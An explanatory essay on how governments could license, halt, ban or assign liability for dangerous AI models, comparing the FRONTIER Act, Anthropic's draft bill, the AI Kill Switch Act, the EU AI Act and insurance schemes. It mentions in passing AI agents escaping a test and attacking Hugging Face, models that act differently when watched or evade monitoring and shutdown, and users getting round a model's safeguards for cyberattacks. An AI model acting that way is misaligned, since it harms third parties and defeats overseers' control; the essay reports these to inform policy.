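An auditor who finds a dangerous model must report it to someone who can stop it. A government could require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, order them to withdraw one that becomes an urgent danger, ban some systems, or let victims sue afterwards. The European Union can already order a model off its market. In the United States, most of these measures were still proposals in early December 2026, although in June the government had used a law Congress wrote for other purposes to stop two models.

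### Permission before release

Under a licensing system, a developer needs an authority's approval before releasing a frontier model, and perhaps before training one. Drug companies already work under a similar rule. They test a new medicine at their own expense, submit the results and wait for a decision. Anderljung and colleagues suggested licences for frontier models, but neither the EU nor the United States has adopted them.

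A licence protects the public only if the developer has to meet a demanding standard to get one. Wasil and colleagues propose a test they call "affirmative safety". A regulator would list the severe risks and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and the developer would have to show that its work keeps the risk below that limit. As an illustration, they suggest limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. This is a strong precautionary principle with numerical limits, so a developer would not have to prove that its model carries no risk.

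The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where a designer must show that a reactor is expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate such a figure because they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. If a reactor has two independent pumps and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates that a developer could combine in this way.

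A developer would learn little from testing alone about the chance that its model contributes to an epidemic. To be 95% confident that the model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, the developer would need about 300,000 varied test conversations with no failures (0.99999 to the power of 300,000 is about 5%). Even then, the chance of an epidemic would also depend on who is asking and what they do next. A model that recognises tests might also behave well only during them.

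Wasil and colleagues want evidence about a model's inner workings and training as well as its output. In one test they describe, examiners train 100 models that behave identically, except that an unknown number would disobey instructions if nobody were watching. The developer has to identify these by examining the models' internal workings. They acknowledged in 2024 that such research had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A regulator that enforced strict limits today might have to refuse a licence to every frontier model, which would amount to a ban until the science improved.

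The limits would also have to specify a period. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a biological attack. Every model meets the limit, but together they create a risk of about 1 in 2,500 a year.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would license the organisations that assess very large developers, but not the developers or their models. These assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model might save 1,000 lives through better medicines but have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or 100 deaths on average. It would pass this test, although its risk is a hundred times the limit that Wasil and colleagues use as an example. The test allows more useful models to reach the public, but it also gives developers an incentive to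 exaggerate the benefits.

### Howard's objection to licences

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, made the best-known case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A regulator that insisted on such a guarantee would have to keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a restricted service, such as a chatbot, so open-weight models of that power would disappear.

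People inside the licensed companies would still have the full model, which Howard considers far more powerful than any restricted service. If AI becomes as capable as its developers expect, these few companies could become more powerful than states. Others would try to catch up by training their own models or by using bribery and blackmail to steal the weights, so the dangerous technology would spread anyway, mostly to unscrupulous people. Newcomers would need permission to compete, and the established companies would try to capture the licensing board, which Howard thinks could become "the most powerful group in the world". He would rather regulate risky uses, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and let the public defend itself with open models.

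Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The later Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test, is a counterexample.

His faith in open defence also rests mostly on experience with software. When a model finds a flaw in a web server, a defender with the same model can find it too and may repair it within a day. But a defender may need months to develop and distribute a vaccine against a virus designed with a model's help, even with access to the same model. The case for open models is therefore stronger for cybersecurity than for biology.

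The worry that licensing would concentrate power is harder to answer. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model even without licences, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt universities and most start-ups. A licence could also require its holder to give independent researchers access. But licensing would probably end the open release of the strongest models for as long as users can remove their safeguards, as Howard predicted. The licensing board would also answer to a government, which might use it against companies it dislikes.

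### Voluntary review and the order against Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review under which a developer may give federal agencies access to a new model for up to 30 days before its wider release. According to Mondaq, the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, and the framework covers models whose hacking abilities reach a classified threshold. A model that is dangerous only in biology may therefore not qualify.

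Ten days later, Anthropic had to withdraw its models anyway. It had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards for public use. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, after reports that users could get round the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic had to shut out everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality in time. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two models stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions.

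The department relied on export controls, which normally govern transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this approach unprecedented because the order targeted the mere use of a model. A commentary by LawAI, a legal think tank, described the result as a "de facto licensing regime" and concluded that Congress urgently needed to write a proper framework.

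The episode shows that the government can stop a hosted model within hours. It also illustrates Howard's fear, since Anthropic was in a legal battle with the Pentagon over military uses of its models at the time. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the order. But no statute set how dangerous a model had to be before the department could act, so outsiders had no standard for judging the decision.

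Anthropic supported such a power in principle, and had published a policy framework two days before it lost access to its own models. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) reports that the framework asked for "legal authority to block or deter" the deployment of catastrophically dangerous models.

### Four powers to stop a model

Three American proposals would create such an authority, and the EU already has one. They differ mainly in who decides and what has to happen first.

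| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | AI Kill Switch Act | EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| What has to be true | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable, imminent risk of the same size | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
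| Which dangers count | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting alone; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Resisting shutdown, hiding from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended harm of at least 10 deaths or $100 million | Mainly systemic risks, but also breaches of the Act |
| Status in early December 2026 | Pending in the House; one sponsor is rewriting it | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes | Introduced in July | In force, with fines since August |

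Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.

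Anthropic drafted its own bill and showed it privately to members of Congress. After *Politico* published it in October, safety advocates objected so strongly that the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, however, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

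The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require large companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most expensive systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and disobeying it could cost $20 million a day. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI among the bill's supporters.

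In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider of a general-purpose model add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a formal dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider makes in it binding.

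### One dangerous model under each rule

Suppose a large developer has sold access to a new model in America and Europe for a month. Independent evaluators run a supervised laboratory trial with a harmless virus. Of 20 novices allowed to consult the model, 14 complete the hardest steps, compared with one of 20 allowed to use only the internet. The evaluators conclude that the model would help just as much with a deadly virus. The developer's filters block most requests for such help, but a wording that gets past them is circulating online. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to make a weapon. The developer needs three weeks to repair the filters and wants to keep selling access in the meantime.

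Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act that day. The order could be narrow, such as one requiring the developer to block all questions about virology until it had repaired the filter. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and this risk is already present, even if nobody is planning an attack. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. No court could review the provisional order until a final one had replaced it, unless the developer challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. Once the filter worked, the Secretary would have to lift the order.

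Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge. The virus is one of the three permitted causes and could easily kill more than 50 people, so the case would probably depend on whether the danger was imminent. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but this judge would have to assess a laboratory trial that the developer's experts would dispute.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would not help, because it allows an order only if the Secretary determines that a listed incident "has occurred", and a successful laboratory trial is not one. The bill is narrower than some of its supporters suggest. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Lieu's office also cited Fable 5 as a problem the bill addresses, but weak safeguards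 alone would not permit a shutdown order.

The European Commission could ask the developer to strengthen the filter or withdraw the model. It would probably want to evaluate the model itself first, since it can demand new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Withdrawing the model would not protect anyone from users elsewhere who can still reach it.

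Small changes to the case produce different answers.

| Situation | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act | EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on sale helps novices make a deadly virus; no attack yet | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, in the EU |
| The same, but with a nerve agent | Yes | No | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Model on sale hides one action from a customer's monitoring software; no harm | Only if it reveals a catastrophic risk | Only if it reveals a catastrophic risk | Yes | Possibly |
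| Unreleased model escapes the developer's control | Yes, if the risk is large enough | Yes, if the risk is large enough | Probably not | Unclear |

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government intervene over a harmless act of concealment but not over strong evidence that a model helps people make weapons. It is also unclear when the bill's exclusion for testing applies. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, but the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and the agents had already left theirs. Congress could fix both problems by extending the bill to cover credible evidence of danger and any escape from a test.

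None of these powers works well on open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act's orders would also cover altered versions of a model, but they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. They would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights.

### A minister or a judge

Anthropic's draft would make it harder for a government to halt a model out of spite, since a judge would have to see the evidence first. It would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could therefore make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He is probably right, if the June order was lawful. The Commerce Department could no longer act alone against a model like Fable 5, and it would have no case to bring against a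 model that helped people make nerve agents.

The FRONTIER Act would also replace other federal powers over imminent catastrophic risks, including the president's, with a broad new power for the Secretary. To discourage abuse, it would require the Secretary to give reasons, notify Congress within three days and publish final orders. If the June order had come under this law, the company would have known what it was accused of and what it had to fix. A government could still try to avoid these limits by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

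Whether the Secretary should be able to act before a court rules depends on which mistake is worse. A wrongful provisional order could cost a developer up to 45 days of sales, a loss that a large company can prepare for. If a judge needs an extra week to understand the biology, somebody may copy the dangerous instructions in that week, and no later ruling can undo that. This favours letting the Secretary act first, provided that a court can review the order soon afterwards. The July bill delays that review longer than necessary.

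### Bans on superintelligence

Some legislators want to ban certain AI systems before anyone builds them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence, a term that usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the country had a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks. The pause could last months or indefinitely, depending on whether and when Congress created the agency.

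A ban needs to define the point at which developers must stop. According to a summary quoted by WLRN, the bill covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Crowell & Moring lists further criteria, some of which existing software already meets. They include the abilities to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

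| Criterion | Chess program | Computer worm | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds human performance | At one task | No | At some tasks |
| Speeds up AI research | No | No | Probably |
| Gets into secured systems without authorisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps running when people try to shut it down | No | Yes | No public evidence |

If meeting one criterion is enough, the ban would cover today's frontier models and perhaps a computer worm from the 1980s, which was clearly not superintelligent. If a system has to meet all of them, the ban might not apply until a model could already resist shutdown, when it would be too late to enforce. The first criterion also leaves open whether a system has to match an average person or the best experts, and in how many fields. The power to overthrow a government is a much clearer sign of superintelligence, but no developer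 can safely test for it.

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who co-sponsored the ban, plans a conditional version called the Human Control Over AI Act, which he had not introduced by mid-November. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards was in place. "Capable" is again hard to define. AI systems already help to build their successors, so a loose reading would cover models that people use every day. A strict reading would cover only a model that can design, train and test its successor without help, and a developer might not know it had such a model until the model had done so.

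A rule about conduct would be easier to enforce. Congress could, for example, forbid companies from starting a large training run unless a named person had reviewed and approved the design. An inspector could check this in the company's records without judging how intelligent the model was.

Khanna's bill would also punish employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. Personal penalties might help an engineer refuse a reckless order. But evaluators regularly switch off a model's filters to find out what it can do, so the bill would need an exception for testing.

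Other Democrats want similar limits. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and create an independent safety agency. A Democratic Congress might debate such bills seriously, but Trump could veto them.

### Lawsuits after harm

Liability does not require anyone to define a dangerous model in advance. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no legislator has thought of.

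American victims can already sue a careless developer for negligence. A company cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 1932 case in which a tugboat lost cargo because it had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. Voluntary standards for managing AI risks can also acquire legal force, since a court may treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

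Existing law covers hacking by AI agents less well. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, but it applies to people who intentionally get into a computer, and a developer whose agents escape from a test did not intend that. Two bills would give victims a clearer right to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. Neither had become law by December. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were also working on a bill that, according to *Politico*, would make AI companies legally responsible for reducing the harms of their models. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for liability rules.

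The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless they had caused death or serious injury by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might be willing to assess the most dangerous models, but careless assessors would have less to fear from lawsuits.

The EU abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. A revised product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but companies such as Hugging Face have no claim of their own.

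### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

Lawsuits give companies a good incentive to take precautions only if the companies could pay the damages. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a precaution that costs $0.5 billion would remove the risk. The precaution would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm (1% of $100 billion), so society would gain $0.5 billion on average.

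The developer has only $20 billion. If the disaster happens, it goes bankrupt, and its victims never receive the other $80 billion. Its own average loss is therefore $0.2 billion (1% of $20 billion), and spending $0.5 billion to avoid that loss would leave it $0.3 billion worse off. By the reasoning in the tugboat case, a court would readily find it negligent for skipping the precaution, but only after the disaster, when the firm had no money left to pay damages.

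These figures also hold only if victims always win. If victims had only an even chance of proving which model caused the harm, the firm's average loss would fall to $0.1 billion.

Compulsory insurance could correct the incentive. Suppose the law requires the firm to insure itself before it releases the model, and an insurer charges 1% of the cover, or almost nothing if the firm has taken the precaution. (Real premiums would be higher, to cover the insurer's costs and profit.)

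| Cover the law requires | Yearly premium without the precaution | Firm's average loss of its own assets | What the precaution saves the firm | Gain after paying $0.5 billion for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| $30 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | None |
| $80 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |

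With $80 billion of insurance cover, the firm faces the full cost of the danger and takes the precaution out of self-interest alone. Victims would also receive their money. The insurer would want to inspect the firm's safeguards before setting a premium, so it would have a financial reason to hire strict auditors.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the firm pays $0.8 billion whether or not it takes the precaution, which again saves it only $0.2 billion. If the full $100 billion were insured at a flat price, the precaution would save the firm nothing, so insurance would make it less careful than before.

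Few insurers could pay out $80 billion for one event, and they have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. The nuclear industry had a similar problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American operators to carry insurance and caps their liability at the maximum cover available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that this arrangement offers victims quick payment but does nothing to limit the damage an accident can do. They suggest that a similar cap could reward AI developers that submit to federal certification. But if Congress capped liability at $20 billion, the precaution in the example would again be worth only $0.2 billion to the firm, and somebody would have to check directly that the firm had taken it.
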